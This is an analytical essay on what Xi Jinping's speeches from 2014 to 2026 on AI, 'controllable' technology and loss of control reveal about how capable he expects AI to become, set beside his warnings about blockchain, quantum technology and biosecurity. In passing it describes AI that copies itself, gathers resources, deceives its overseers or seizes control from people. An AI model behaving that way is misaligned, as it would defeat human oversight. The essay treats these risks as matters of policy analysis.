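| Claim | Occasion | Lowest step | What would take it higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a "new engine" of world growth | Shanghai, July 2026 | 1 | Growth far faster than any earlier technology produced |
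| The AI revolution brings new ways of producing, living, learning and working | Party School, January 2026 | 1 | Production that needs few workers (step 2) |
| AI is moving from the digital world into the physical world | Shanghai, July 2026 | 1 | Robots that can take over most manual jobs (step 2) |
| Algorithms take part in decisions | Shanghai, July 2026 | 1 | Systems whose judgement equals people's on most subjects (step 3) |
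| AI will speed up discovery in every field | Politburo, April 2025 | 1 | Systems that choose the questions and do the research themselves (step 3 or 4) |

Step 1 is enough for all five claims, though none of them rules out the higher steps. The claim about growth is the most open-ended, because Xi gives no figure for the growth he expects. In Shanghai he put the current value of the core industries of China's "smart economy" at 1 trillion yuan or more. China's gross domestic product for 2025 was on track to reach 140 trillion yuan, according to Bloomberg's *Xi touts China’s AI, chip wins in triumphant New Year’s speech* (2025). The smart-economy figure is about 0.7% of that, so if AI is to be an engine of the whole economy, most of its effect must still be to come.

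His other examples in Shanghai were smart devices in homes, automated manufacturing and a weather-warning system, all of which already exist. He also called AI an asset that "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom", though he was probably not making a point about capability, since the sentence leads into an appeal for international cooperation. The phrase reasonably describes a language model, which learns from what people have written, and it fits a machine that gives people access to existing knowledge better than one that goes beyond it.

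Xi's claim about discovery could rank highest on the scale. In Xinhua's Chinese report of the April 2025 session, his phrase is 以人工智能引领科研范式变革. The first character, 以, means "with" or "by means of", so people are to use AI to lead a change in how science works. This slightly favours the view that he sees AI as a tool for scientists. But Chinese leaders usually phrase orders this way, and Xi would have had to tell officials to do something with AI however capable he expected it to become.

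### One technology among several

In his televised New Year address on 31 December 2025, Xi mentioned AI in a list of national achievements. Bloomberg reported that he praised China's large AI models and its progress in chip research. According to the report, he also mentioned humanoid robots, drones and the *Fujian*, a new aircraft carrier with an electromagnetic catapult. In the Chinese text, he describes the robots showing off their "kung fu mode" and the drones painting fireworks in the sky.

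Xi's listing of AI alongside an aircraft carrier is practically no evidence for or against the industrial reading. The address was meant to make viewers proud of the past year, and he would have mentioned Chinese AI models, especially after DeepSeek's success, whether he expected them to remain useful software or to become superhuman.

The Politburo session of 30 January 2026 is more informative. Its subject was "future industries", which Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) describes as the young, high-stakes industries that Beijing thinks will underpin the next phase of global competition. The full text in *Qiushi* lists six fields in which Xi wanted clear progress by 2030:

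- quantum technology
- biomanufacturing
- hydrogen and nuclear fusion energy
- brain-computer interfaces
- embodied intelligence
- sixth-generation (6G) mobile communications

Embodied intelligence is the only form of AI on the list. Xi took the six items from a Party Central Committee decision, so the choice was not his alone. AI in general was already an established industry with its own national programme, so its absence isn't a sign that he thinks little of it. The absence of AGI is more interesting, because the industry ministry had already included it in a funding round with humanoid robots. Xi and the Central Committee evidently didn't regard it as a new source of growth that officials could deliver by 2030.

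Xi also said that these industries take a long time to cultivate and carry high market risk (培育周期长、市场风险大), a remark already in the readout translated by CSIS. In the full text, he called for early, long-term investment and for society to tolerate failure. He wanted officials to explore several technical routes at once, and to start with what is easy and near before moving to what is hard and distant (先易后难、由近及远). This advice is sensible for fusion power but would be odd from someone who thought that a single breakthrough in AI might soon decide everything, although Xi was not giving it about AI in general.

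Trivium concluded from the session that Beijing was "playing a long game" on technology. Kendra Schaefer, who leads its technology policy research, has described the AI race as a "decade-long play". She thinks Beijing cares more about whose industries make the best use of AI than about who has the most advanced model this year. A government could plan ten years ahead because it expects AI to spread slowly, or because it expects AGI in the mid-2030s and wants strong industries by then.

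### The technology that leads the others

Xi singles AI out from other technologies. In April 2025, in CSET's translation, he called it a strategic technology that is "leading a new round" of technological revolution. In 2018 he compared it to the lead goose of a flock (头雁), because progress in AI pulls other fields along. He describes no other technology in such terms in the speeches on AI and future industries discussed so far.

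Of Xi's hopes for AI, this one best supports the view that he expects something larger than electricity. If AI speeds up progress in biology, energy and materials at once, its effect could be greater than that of any earlier invention. If it also speeds up research on AI itself, each generation of systems could help build a better one, which is how many people who expect superintelligence think it will come about.

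But Xi may mean something more modest. The car industry led much of the American economy in the twentieth century by buying steel, rubber and glass and by giving people a reason to build roads. AI could lead in the same way, by creating demand for chips, sensors and power stations and giving older industries better tools. A commentary published on the Chinese trade site Laoyaoba quotes Xi's remark about the lead goose and then describes AI as having the features of a typical general-purpose technology (典型通用技术). Its author was trying to explain why Xi's words were important, and interpreted them at step 1.

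Xi's image of the lead goose also predates generative AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that in those years Chinese leaders understood AI mainly through particular uses, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, rather than as a "transformative platform technology". Xi's image seems to give AI a larger role than that, though Carnegie also says these leaders recognised AI's potential across many sectors.

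We can test what "leading" means to Xi against what he says about the technologies that are supposed to follow. Nine months after he told the Politburo that AI would speed up breakthroughs in every field, he spoke to it about quantum technology, fusion and biomanufacturing. In the full text, he does not predict that AI will bring these technologies sooner, although the speech was a natural occasion to say so. Its only mention of AI is embodied intelligence. For faster progress, Xi relied on basic research, companies, patient investors and talented people.

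He may have left AI out because an earlier session had covered it, and high market risk comes partly from the difficulty of finding customers, which better research would not solve. Still, someone who believed machines would soon do scientists' work would find it hard to discuss the future of six scientific industries without mentioning it. The omission is stronger evidence for the industrial reading than any of the historical comparisons, at least for the period up to 2030.

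## What Xi means by control and loss of control

Xi was already calling for "controllable" technology before his first Politburo speech on AI. In those years the word had more to do with foreign suppliers and hackers than with people losing control of machines. By July 2026 he wanted AI to stay under human control "always", and he called for measures against loss of control (失控). How much this reveals about how capable he expects AI to become depends on whether he meant something different by "control" than he had before.

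### How the phrase reached AI

In September 2014 China's banking regulator told banks that about 75% of the information technology they used should be "secure and controllable" (安全可控) by 2019. It wanted them to limit the risks of outsourcing and foreign supply chains. Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of American electronic spying a year earlier. The National Security Law of 2015 applied the same phrase to core technologies, infrastructure and data. In October 2016 Xi told the Politburo to speed up replacing foreign products with "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) Chinese ones, and to build a "secure and controllable" information technology system.

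A bank's server could meet these demands without containing any AI. The worry was that an American company might stop supplying servers, or that an American agency might be reading the data on them.

The longer form, "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), was in the State Council's AI plan by July 2017, and Xi used it in 2018. His Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 used nouns instead of adjectives and added fairness, as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) quotes it. The adjectives returned in April 2025 and again that July in Geopolitechs' English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China released at that year's World AI Conference. Officials also use the slogan for other technologies. AI Safety in China calls it a well-known slogan for technology, and the minister of state security used it in 2025 for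 technologies generally.

Xi would therefore have called for "controllable" AI in nearly any long speech on the subject, whatever he expected AI to become. To find out what he meant by the word on a particular occasion, we have to look at its context.

### Four kinds of control

In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A fourth possible meaning is that people can direct the machine and stop it. The first three do not ensure the fourth. A Chinese chatbot could refuse every question about the Tiananmen protests, keep out hackers and run entirely on Chinese chips, and still delete a customer's files without being asked.

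Xi has asked for political control of content most plainly when speaking about the news. In January 2019 he told the Politburo to explore using AI to gather and distribute news, and to "harness" algorithms with mainstream values (用主流价值导向驾驭"算法"). He didn't use the word 可控 there, but companies treat such control as a large part of keeping AI safe. AI Safety in China summarised Alibaba's 2025 account of its safety work, which included a library of approved answers to common questions and filters for content that breaks the rules. The newsletter noted that the work was mostly to comply with Chinese regulations, and that Alibaba did not discuss catastrophic risks.

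Security against attack is the meaning closest to the 2014 bank rules. Xi comes close to this meaning whenever he talks about protecting facilities or preventing people from misusing AI.

Independence from foreign suppliers is the easiest meaning of "control" to recognise, because Xi nearly always marks it with the word 自主 ("autonomous"). In his speech to scientists in July 2026, he used 自主保障, a term similar to 自主可控, in asking that China be able to supply its own research instruments, scientific data and academic journals.

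Of the four meanings of control, only human direction of the machine bears on how capable Xi thinks AI might become, and it has the least support in his older texts. The best early example is from 2018, when he asked for safe, reliable and controllable AI shortly after quoting Stephen Hawking on powerful AI.

| Date and audience | Words | What surrounds them | Meaning the context supports |
|---|---|---|---|
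| October 2016, Politburo | 自主可控, 安全可控 | Replacing foreign products | Independence, and security against attack |
| October 2018, Politburo | 安全、可靠、可控 | Jobs, ethics, privacy, Hawking's remark | Human direction, loosely |
| January 2019, Politburo | 驾驭"算法" | News and public opinion | Political control of content |
| April 2025, Politburo | 自主可控 | Chips and basic software | Independence |
| April 2025, Politburo | 安全、可靠、可控 | Laws, monitoring, emergency response | Unclear |
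| January 2026, Politburo | 技术失控 | Ethical breakdown, misuse of data, six new industries | Human direction of technology in general |
| 8 July 2026, scientists | 安全可控 | Ethics, risk warning, protection of facilities | Security and human direction, for all of science |
| 17 July 2026, foreign guests | 始终处于人类控制之下 | Monitoring, misuse | Human direction |
| 17 July 2026, foreign guests | 防范失控 | The speed of AI's progress | Human direction |

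Xi refers most clearly to human direction of AI in the two entries for 17 July 2026. "Human" control there does not refer to dependence on foreign suppliers. It does not refer to censorship either, because a state that can't control what chatbots tell people has not lost control to a machine. So the meaning of control did change. But a demand that people stay in charge can apply even to a machine with very modest abilities.

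### The speech of 8 July

Xi's July 2026 speech to China's scientists was mostly about how to run research. His first five points covered organising large projects, connecting laboratories with industry, training young scientists, spending money better and judging research fairly. Early on, he said that AI was "surging" (蓬勃兴起) and that it rested on advances in neuroscience, cognitive science, computing and mathematics. He added that the situation urges people on and also presses on them (形势催人，也逼人). He then immediately said that China must become more self-reliant in science, so the urgency was about competition.

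The warning opens Xi's sixth and last point. In the full text printed by Hubei Daily (2026), he said that AI and other frontier technologies are being developed and applied ever faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect is increasingly apparent (人工智能等前沿技术加速迭代应用，"双刃剑"效应日益显现).

The subject of that sentence is AI "and other frontier technologies" (等前沿技术). English summaries tend to omit the other technologies. Trivium China, for example, presented the warning as one about AI. The rest of the point also extends beyond AI. Xi wanted ethical standards for "key fields such as AI and life sciences", better risk assessment, early warning, emergency response and stronger protection of important sites and facilities. Protecting sites makes sense for a laboratory that keeps dangerous viruses, but it would do little about a language model that anyone can download.

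The double-edged sword is not a strong image in Chinese. Xi had applied it to AI in 2018, and local officials use it freely. For example, ICS's *How to Wield AI* (2024) translates an article from a regional cyberspace office's website that has "double-edged sword" in its title. The new part is 日益显现 ("more apparent by the day"), which refers to the systems of 2026.

*Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), the English report from the state news agency Xinhua, leaves out the sentence about the sword. It mentions AI once, in a list of fields for major projects, and applies "security and controllability" to science and technology as a whole.

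When Xi gave instructions to the people who build Chinese AI on 8 July, he did not mention loss of control or human control over machines. The omission matters because, if he was seriously worried that their systems might escape their control, he had good reason to tell them so. But he had raised the danger of technology escaping control with the Politburo in January, so he does not discuss the subject only with foreigners.

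### The speech of 17 July

Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference. *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows* (ul Khaliq, 2026) reports that China had held the conference every year since 2018 without him, and that state television broadcast his speech live. After recalling the steam engine, electricity and the internet, he asked his four questions, the first about how people are to live with thinking machines. He then made four proposals, the first for openness and growth and the last two about respect for different civilisations and global governance. He also praised China's record and promised training places and application centres for developing countries.

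The second proposal is about risk, and its title includes 安全可控, the four characters from the 2014 bank rules, as the goal for AI. Xi first said that AI should be a trusted tool (可信工具) for humanity. He asked his listeners to take seriously all of AI's "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险) and to build systems of law, monitoring, warning and emergency response. These should hold a "bottom line" of safety, prevent abuse and malicious use, and ensure that AI always remains under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). He ended by criticizing countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, plainly referring to the United States.

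Later, when Xi described China's own policy, he repeated the slogan and compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day. He said it should run both fast and steadily. Near the end he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控).

In Chinese, that last sentence doesn't specify who might lose control of what. The subject of the first half is "the development of AI technology" (人工智能技术发展). Xi could have been thinking of individual systems that ignore instructions, an industry that moves too fast for its regulators, or both. The vagueness isn't peculiar to him. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for AI in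 Chinese writing. It gave the ordinary word two senses: something fails to work according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to steer and manage it. A lift that stops between floors is out of control in the first sense. The second sense is closer to what people fear about superintelligence, though it also covers a computer virus.

### "Inherent and secondary risks"

Arcesati and Xiaomeng Lu both noticed Xi's phrase 内生和衍生风险. 内生 means arising from within and 衍生 means derived, so Xi was distinguishing dangers in the technology itself from dangers that follow from it. Translating 衍生 as "secondary" is slightly misleading because it makes those risks sound less important.

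Chinese specialists were already dividing up AI's risks in roughly this way. National Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to put Xi's 2023 initiative into practice. According to a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, *AI Safety Governance Framework*, the inherent risks include bias, tampering, attacks that use inputs designed to trick a model, poor interpretability (people can't tell why a system gave its answer) and weak robustness (the system fails when conditions change). A program that reads X-rays can have all of these problems.

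The framework discusses AI that gathers resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from people, but National Technical Committee 260 classed that danger as an ethical risk of applying AI rather than an inherent one. If Xi's drafters had the committee's categories in mind, rogue AI would belong with his "secondary" risks, and his "inherent" risks would be the more ordinary ones.

*Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the risks of large language models into those caused by the model's internal complexity, which it calls 内生, and those caused by the model's interaction with the outside world. It then sorts the risks into high, medium and low with a modified version of DREAD, a scheme that programmers use to rate threats to software. This is the vocabulary of computer security, where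 people have to plan for both faults in the product and attacks by intruders.

The phrase does add to what Xi told the Politburo in 2018, when the dangers he listed were things AI might do to society. By July 2026 he was also saying that some of the danger is in the system itself, even if nobody misuses it. Arcesati thinks this distinction could mean he worries about design flaws in models and unpredictable behavior. That seems a fair inference, but it doesn't show that he expects AI to become highly capable, because a system can be unreliable without being intelligent.

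### The case that Xi has advanced systems in mind

Supporters of the frontier reading can still make a decent argument from the word "always" (始终) in the Shanghai speech. Xi asked for a guarantee that AI will always remain under human control, which covers future systems as well as present ones. Nobody asks for that guarantee about a lathe, because nobody can imagine a lathe escaping human control. They could argue that the guarantee is worth asking for only if some of these AI systems might be hard to control.

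He also listed human control separately from misuse. A criminal who uses AI to write a virus is controlling the AI, so the demand for human control ought to cover something else, such as a machine that does what nobody wants. This argument is weaker in Chinese than it looks in English, because the clause about human control comes at the end of a series and could simply sum up the purpose of the laws, monitoring and prevention of misuse. But Xi returned to the subject at the end of the speech without mentioning misuse.

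The link with speed is probably the strongest part of the argument, because it suggests that the danger grows with AI's capabilities, as people who fear superintelligence believe.

The subject has also moved up, as Lu noticed, and was the second of four proposals in Shanghai. Arcesati calls the Shanghai speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. That is true of texts published in his name, but *The Star* reported a similar warning from his January speech at the Party School.

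The "inherent" risks and the demand for human control come from a single passage, which shares much of its wording with the conference chair's statement, so we should treat them as one piece of evidence. The closing sentence about loss of control is a second. Xi was also late to the subject, which the standards committee had described in 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in the committee's second framework, published in September 2025, alongside the Party's usual attention to the information AI gives people. By the following July, a speechwriter could have taken the term from official documents whether or not Xi believed AI would become superhuman.

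### The replies

The most common reply is that Xi called AI a tool and a horse in the same speech, and people own and use both. On this view, his warnings are minor caveats in a speech about growth.

The verb Xi used in 2019 for what values should do to algorithms, 驾驭, originally meant driving a horse, and Tsinghua's researchers begin their definition of control with the same verb. A horse is much stronger and faster than its rider, whose skill lies in directing an animal that could throw him. The image therefore suits a very powerful AI at least as well as a weak one, and is poor evidence that Xi expects little of AI. It does suggest that he thinks people can stay in control. But horses don't outwit people, and someone who expected AI to do so would probably choose a different image.

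Calling AI a tool is harder to interpret, because it expresses a wish. Two days before the speech, *Qiushi* published *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans* (2026) under Wen Ping, a pen name the journal uses for commentaries. "Forever remain" suggests that the author could imagine technology ceasing to be a tool. Arcesati probably had this essay in mind when she wrote that the Party seems to lean toward a broad idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power. She contrasts this with Western debates about extinction.

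A week after the speech, the Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, gave an example of that wider idea in a series on Xi's four questions. In *如果AI代替我们来思考* (2026) ("If AI thinks in our place"), the journalist Wang Meihua worried about students who hand their essays over to chatbots and never learn to think. She also wrote that AI is good at summarising and piecing together what is already known but cannot create something out of nothing. That is a much lower estimate of AI than one would expect from a newspaper preparing its readers for superintelligence, though it is one journalist's estimate and Xi may not share it.

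A better reply is that loss of control can describe systems people already have. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching the web, writing code and sending messages, without a person approving each one. Agents were the theme of the 2026 conference. Samm Sacks of the research institute New America attended sessions where speakers debated whether agents should have legal status, and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from the factory until they are taken out of use, so that officials could monitor them. At the same time, China's cyberspace regulator published an initiative on governing agents. An agent with access to a company's accounts could pay the wrong people a great deal of money before anyone noticed. A leader concerned about such mistakes would ask for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as Xi did.

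Arcesati thinks it isn't clear, from the speech or from other policy signals, that China's leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. In his third proposal, Xi asks people to shape the values of AI (人工智能的价值观) with the common values of humanity, and a safety researcher might describe alignment in nearly the same words. But the proposal is about protecting the world's cultures from erosion, so he more likely meant controlling, on an international scale, what chatbots tell users about history and religion. He didn't use 对齐, the Chinese technical term for alignment, in the speech.

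When Chinese models were well behind American ones, Lu writes, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought it enough to regulate how companies used them. They also considered the risk of extinction less imminent than some Western researchers did. Now that Chinese models are close to the best American ones, she thinks, China's leaders have more to gain from showing that they understand and share foreign audiences' concerns. The Chinese company Moonshot AI timed the release of Kimi K3, a powerful model that alarmed American policymakers, to coincide with the conference. If Lu is right, Xi changed his language because Chinese models had nearly caught up, and he need not have raised his estimate of how capable AI will eventually become.

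The government's next steps would help decide between these views. Kendra Schaefer expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Tests for whether a model can copy itself or deceive its overseers would suggest that officials take the stronger sense of 失控 seriously, while tests for forbidden opinions would suggest the older concern with content. Lu observed in July that China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

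### The step these words require

All of Xi's remarks about control could be true at step 1 of the scale, where AI is a technology as significant as electricity and people still do the work. A machine at that step can be biased and unpredictable, and it can run out of control, as the Morris worm did in 1988. A chatbot would be enough to raise his question about thinking machines. The two July speeches therefore commit him to the view that AI is more dangerous than his economic remarks imply, but not to the view that it will be more capable.

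Xi's remarks on control make one version of the industrial reading less plausible, that he sees AI as simply a better kind of electricity. If he did, he would have little reason to ask that it always stay under human control, or to say that the need for safeguards rises with its progress. He seems to accept that AI can do things its makers did not intend, and that this will matter more as it improves. The speeches provide no further evidence for the other half of the frontier reading, that he wants China to build AGI as a prize.

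Xi's drafters could have used stronger language, such as the committee's description of AI that copies itself and competes with people for control. That description was in a document officials had written to carry out Xi's own initiative. Such AI would normally need to plan and deceive about as well as a person, which puts it at step 3 at least. The drafters could also have mentioned superintelligence. On the day Xi spoke, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance released a report at the conference on the ethics of the "age of ASI" (artificial superintelligence), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026). Xi used the general word and did not describe the machines. A president opening a diplomatic conference might do that whatever he believed, so the choice is only weak evidence against the frontier reading.

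Three days later, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government on AI, said on state television that Xi was placing AI in the long history of technology (CCTV News, *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity*, 2026). The commentators on the programme did not present the speech as a warning about superhuman machines.

Suppose a leader who expects superhuman AI would be 1.5 times as likely as one who doesn't to speak as Xi did in July (this number is also invented). An analyst who started with a 20% chance that Xi expects it would move to about 27%. A much larger factor is hard to defend, because AI agents, Chinese models near the frontier and a conference full of foreign guests would each have given a leader who doesn't expect superhuman AI a reason to talk about losing control of AI in the summer of 2026.

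## Xi's warnings about AI beside his warnings about other dangers

Xi's warnings about AI would be better evidence of what he expects from it if he gave them only about AI, because something about AI would then probably have prompted them. A leader who warns about most new technologies in the same words is probably following a habit, and we can't learn from that habit how capable he thinks any one of them will become.

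The comparison has to use one kind of text, because Xi speaks differently to the Politburo than to foreign guests. Apart from AI, he has led Politburo study sessions on blockchain (the shared digital ledger technology behind Bitcoin), quantum technology, biosecurity and the online environment. Xinhua's readouts of these sessions are about 1,000 to 1,800 Chinese characters long.

### Five study sessions

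The Chinese wording in the table comes from Xinhua's readouts on blockchain and biosecurity and the *People's Daily* text of the readout on quantum technology. For the two sessions of 2025, CSIS prints the Chinese readout on AI beside its translation, and its *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) does the same for the readout on the online environment.

| Session | How Xi described the danger | Remedies he ordered | Share of the text on risk |
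|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain, 24 October 2019 | "Security risks" (安全风险) that officials should study | Safeguards suited to the technology, self-discipline by developers and platforms, governing the internet by law (依法治网) | 10% |
| Quantum technology, 16 October 2020 | No danger from the technology itself, only "international risks and challenges" (国际风险挑战) | Independence from foreign suppliers (自主可控), secure supply chains | None on the technology's own dangers |
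| Biosecurity, 29 September 2021 | Old problems and new risks on top of each other (相互叠加), foreign threats mixed with domestic ones | Laws, monitoring and early warning, emergency plans, stockpiles, laboratory rules, ethics reviews | Nearly all |
| AI, 25 April 2025 | Risks and challenges "never encountered before" (前所未遇) | Laws, rules for applications, ethical norms, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | 11% |
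| Online environment, 28 November 2025 | "Online chaos" (网络乱象) that pollutes public morals and harms people's interests | Crackdowns, cutting off profits, laws, education, licensing, graded supervision | 9% on the chaos itself |

The percentages are approximate because they come from counting characters by hand: about 140 of 1,375 for blockchain, 110 of 1,020 for AI and 100 of 1,100 for online chaos. They also depend on what counts as risk. Nearly all of the November 2025 session was about governing the internet, so a looser definition would raise its share to most of the text.

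Xi's 2025 warning about AI takes up about as much space as his 2019 warning about blockchain. Each fills the second-to-last paragraph of its document, and the one on blockchain is slightly longer. The blockchain document already had a whole paragraph on safety, though Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, in DigiChina's 2025 forum, thought this unusual for such a document. Some of the phrasing is also similar. Xi told officials to explore blockchain's "laws of development" (发展规律) and to grasp AI's "trends and laws" of development (发展趋势和规律).

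Blockchain worried Beijing for ordinary reasons. Chinese regulators had banned the sale of new digital currencies to investors in 2017 because of speculation and fraud, and Xi presumably didn't expect the technology to become superhuman. So a paragraph of warnings in a study-session readout is roughly what we should expect for any new technology that has begun to cause trouble.

The quantum session is more surprising because its readout contains no warning about quantum technology, even though a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects banks and governments. Xi called the technology a "major disruptive technological innovation" (重大颠覆性技术创新) that shakes and rebuilds older technological systems, but the danger he had in mind was foreign pressure on China's technology.

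Xi seems to warn about technologies because people already use them, rather than because he expects a lot from them. He had high hopes for quantum technology but gave no reported warning about it, while he described blockchain more modestly and spent a full paragraph warning about it. In 2020 hardly anybody outside a laboratory had used a quantum computer, whereas by April 2025 AI was in everyday use. If this explanation is correct, the 2025 warning reflects how far AI had spread, and we can't tell from its length how intelligent he expects AI to become.

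The quantum readout also weakens two arguments about Xi's hopes for AI. In 2020 he said that quantum technology would lead the direction of a new round of technological revolution (将引领新一轮科技革命和产业变革方向), so he does not necessarily put AI above every other technology when he says that it is leading the same revolution. He also repeated two stock terms for frontier science from the 2018 AI session: he used "disruptive" for quantum technology and praised young scientists who dare to enter its "no man's land" (无人区). His 2018 call for "disruptive" breakthroughs in AI therefore need not have presupposed AGI, as the Jamestown Foundation thought it did.

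### AI and biosecurity

Xi's remedies for AI resemble those for biological dangers much more than those for blockchain. In September 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, he asked for better biosecurity laws, a network for monitoring and early warning, emergency plans with a rapid response mechanism, and strict ethics reviews of research. Most of what he ordered for AI in April 2025 is on that list. He had wanted officials to follow blockchain developments closely, but Xinhua did not report him asking for an early-warning or emergency system.

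This is some evidence that Xi thinks AI could do sudden and widespread harm. Governments prepare emergency responses for things that can go wrong within days, such as an outbreak. An emergency response is of little use against a slow problem like the effect of chatbots on students' essays. But viruses do enormous damage without any intelligence, so a leader can put AI in the same class without expecting it to outthink anyone.

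Xi's calls for monitoring AI are weaker evidence of how capable he expects it to become than his calls for emergency response, because he asks for monitoring in almost every area. In 2019 he asked for better monitoring of markets, and he has asked for the same with animal diseases and drug-resistant microbes. In January 2026 he extended the whole formula he uses for AI, including emergency response, to his "future industries".

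The biosecurity readout is nearly all about risk because its subject was a danger, whereas the AI sessions were about a technology Xi wants to develop. The table therefore does not show that biological threats worried him nine times as much. His remarks on biotechnology as an industry are a fairer comparison. He wanted officials to promote new crop varieties and medicines in an orderly way, on condition that the work was strictly supervised, lawful and guaranteed to be safe. This is close to his usual instruction on AI, which is to develop it and keep it safe.

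### AI at the session on the online environment

Seven months after the AI session, Xi spoke to the Politburo about the internet and mentioned AI in passing. He said that AI, big data and other new technologies bring challenges to governing the online environment and also provide "new supporting conditions" (新的支持条件), which CSIS translates a little more positively as "new opportunities". He then called for encouraging such technologies.

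CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) introduces its translation with the judgement that Xi appears to view AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet. That seems right, and it bears on Victor Shih's suggestion that Party leaders fear someone will use AI to usurp their power. If Xi thought AI was already escaping the Party's control, a session on controlling what people see online would have been a natural place to say so. He may still fear AI in other settings, such as the army or the banking system.

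His harshest words at that session were for the people behind online chaos. He said officials must "dare to draw the sword" (敢于亮剑) against them, cut off their profits and remove the soil in which the chaos grows. Wang Hsin-hsien (2025), a specialist in Chinese politics at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, reads the session in *中共第23次集體學習「加強網絡生態治理」之分析* as raising network security to the level of regime security, meaning the survival of Party rule. Nothing in the AI readout of the same year is as combative as the call to draw the sword.

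### How far these readouts can be trusted

Five readouts are a small sample. Wang puts the average since 2002 at about forty study sessions per five-year term, and most have nothing to do with technology. The eight sessions that CSIS lists from October 2024 to January 2026 include ones on border regions, religion and Party discipline. One more session on a new technology could change the pattern, depending on how long its warning was.

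Xi also came to stress security more in general. In February 2025, two months before the AI session, he led a session on public safety. According to Xinhua, he told officials that development is a hard truth and that "security is also a hard truth" (安全也是硬道理). The first half is Deng Xiaoping's maxim from 1992, and Xi's addition puts security on a par with growth. So we should expect somewhat more about risk in any readout from 2025 than in one from 2019. That makes it more striking that risk took up almost the same share of the AI readout as of the blockchain one.

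Xinhua's cuts are a bigger problem. It left Xi's mention of Hawking out of its 2018 AI readout, and his mention of technology escaping control out of its readout on future industries. It may also have cut a warning about quantum computers, or a long passage about fraud from the blockchain speech. The table shows only how much risk Xinhua reported in each case, and the full speeches could differ a good deal.

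### The speech on major risks, January 2019

On 21 January 2019, twelve weeks after the first AI session, Xi gave a speech at the Central Party School on the dangers facing China. He spoke to provincial and ministerial leaders and the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost group. CSIS's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks* translates the official summary. Xi covered both AI and the country's other dangers in this speech, which makes his warnings easier to compare than remarks made in different years to different audiences.

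Xi spoke about politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and the Party. He told officials to watch for "black swans" (rare, surprising events) and "grey rhinos" (large, visible dangers that people ignore).

AI appears once in the summary, in the last of six sentences on science and technology, where Xi asks for early warning and new laws. That sentence also covers gene editing, medical diagnostics, self-driving cars, drones and service robots. The other five are mostly about the weakness of Chinese research, including duplicated spending, scattered teams and institutions with unclear roles. Judging from the summary, his main concern in this field was that China would fall behind.

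The list of fields fits the idea that Xi warns about technologies already causing trouble. Two months earlier, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, to worldwide condemnation. Most of the other items are machines and programs already in use or on trial. Some of these, such as a service robot that delivers food in a hotel, are unlikely to need a law because of their intelligence.

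Xi had quoted Hawking to the Politburo the previous October. In January he apparently gave a wider group of officials nothing like it, though he was speaking about catastrophes. Xinhua may have cut it again. But he also attached no adjective to the danger from AI in the summary we have, while he attached strong ones to several others:

- **The Party:** Xi named four dangers (slackness of spirit, lack of ability, distance from the people, and corruption) and called them "sharp and severe" (具有尖锐性和严峻性).
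- **Corruption:** The struggle against it was still "severe and complex" (严峻复杂), and officials had to fight a "protracted battle".
- **The outside world:** China's external environment was "complex and severe" (复杂严峻), with more sources of turbulence.
- **The economy:** It was "stable but with changes, and with worries in the changes" (稳中有变、变中有忧).

In January 2019, Xi therefore seems to have seen AI as a matter for lawmakers and research planners, and as a much smaller danger than corruption or an economic downturn. The speech predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether he still ranked the dangers this way after its release.

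### "Unprecedented" and "controllable" in other speeches

Wagner and Zhou found the word "unprecedented" new in the leadership's remarks on AI's risks, but Xi uses it freely about other things. In October 2020 he told the Central Committee that China's development faced an "unprecedentedly complex environment" (前所未有的复杂环境), according to a published text of the speech. He was talking about the pandemic, protectionism and tension with other powers. An article in Hunan Daily (2021) on his view of risk refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges" (前所未有的风险挑战) facing the country as a whole. The wording is the journalist's, but it shows how ordinary the phrase had become four years before the AI session.

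Searching English translations would turn up more cases than there are in the Chinese. For example, the CSIS translation of the January 2019 speech has "unprecedented world changes" where the Chinese has only "great changes in the world" (世界大变局). The translator probably took "unprecedented" from the longer set phrase, "great changes unseen in a century" (百年未有之大变局).

The word Xi applied to AI's risks, 前所未遇 ("never encountered before"), is rarer. It does not appear in the other four readouts or the 2019 speech. This is weak evidence that he sees AI's dangers as different in kind from other dangers. But he paired it with 前所未有, his word for the opportunities, and Chinese writers like to vary one character in such a pair, so a drafter could have chosen it for rhythm.

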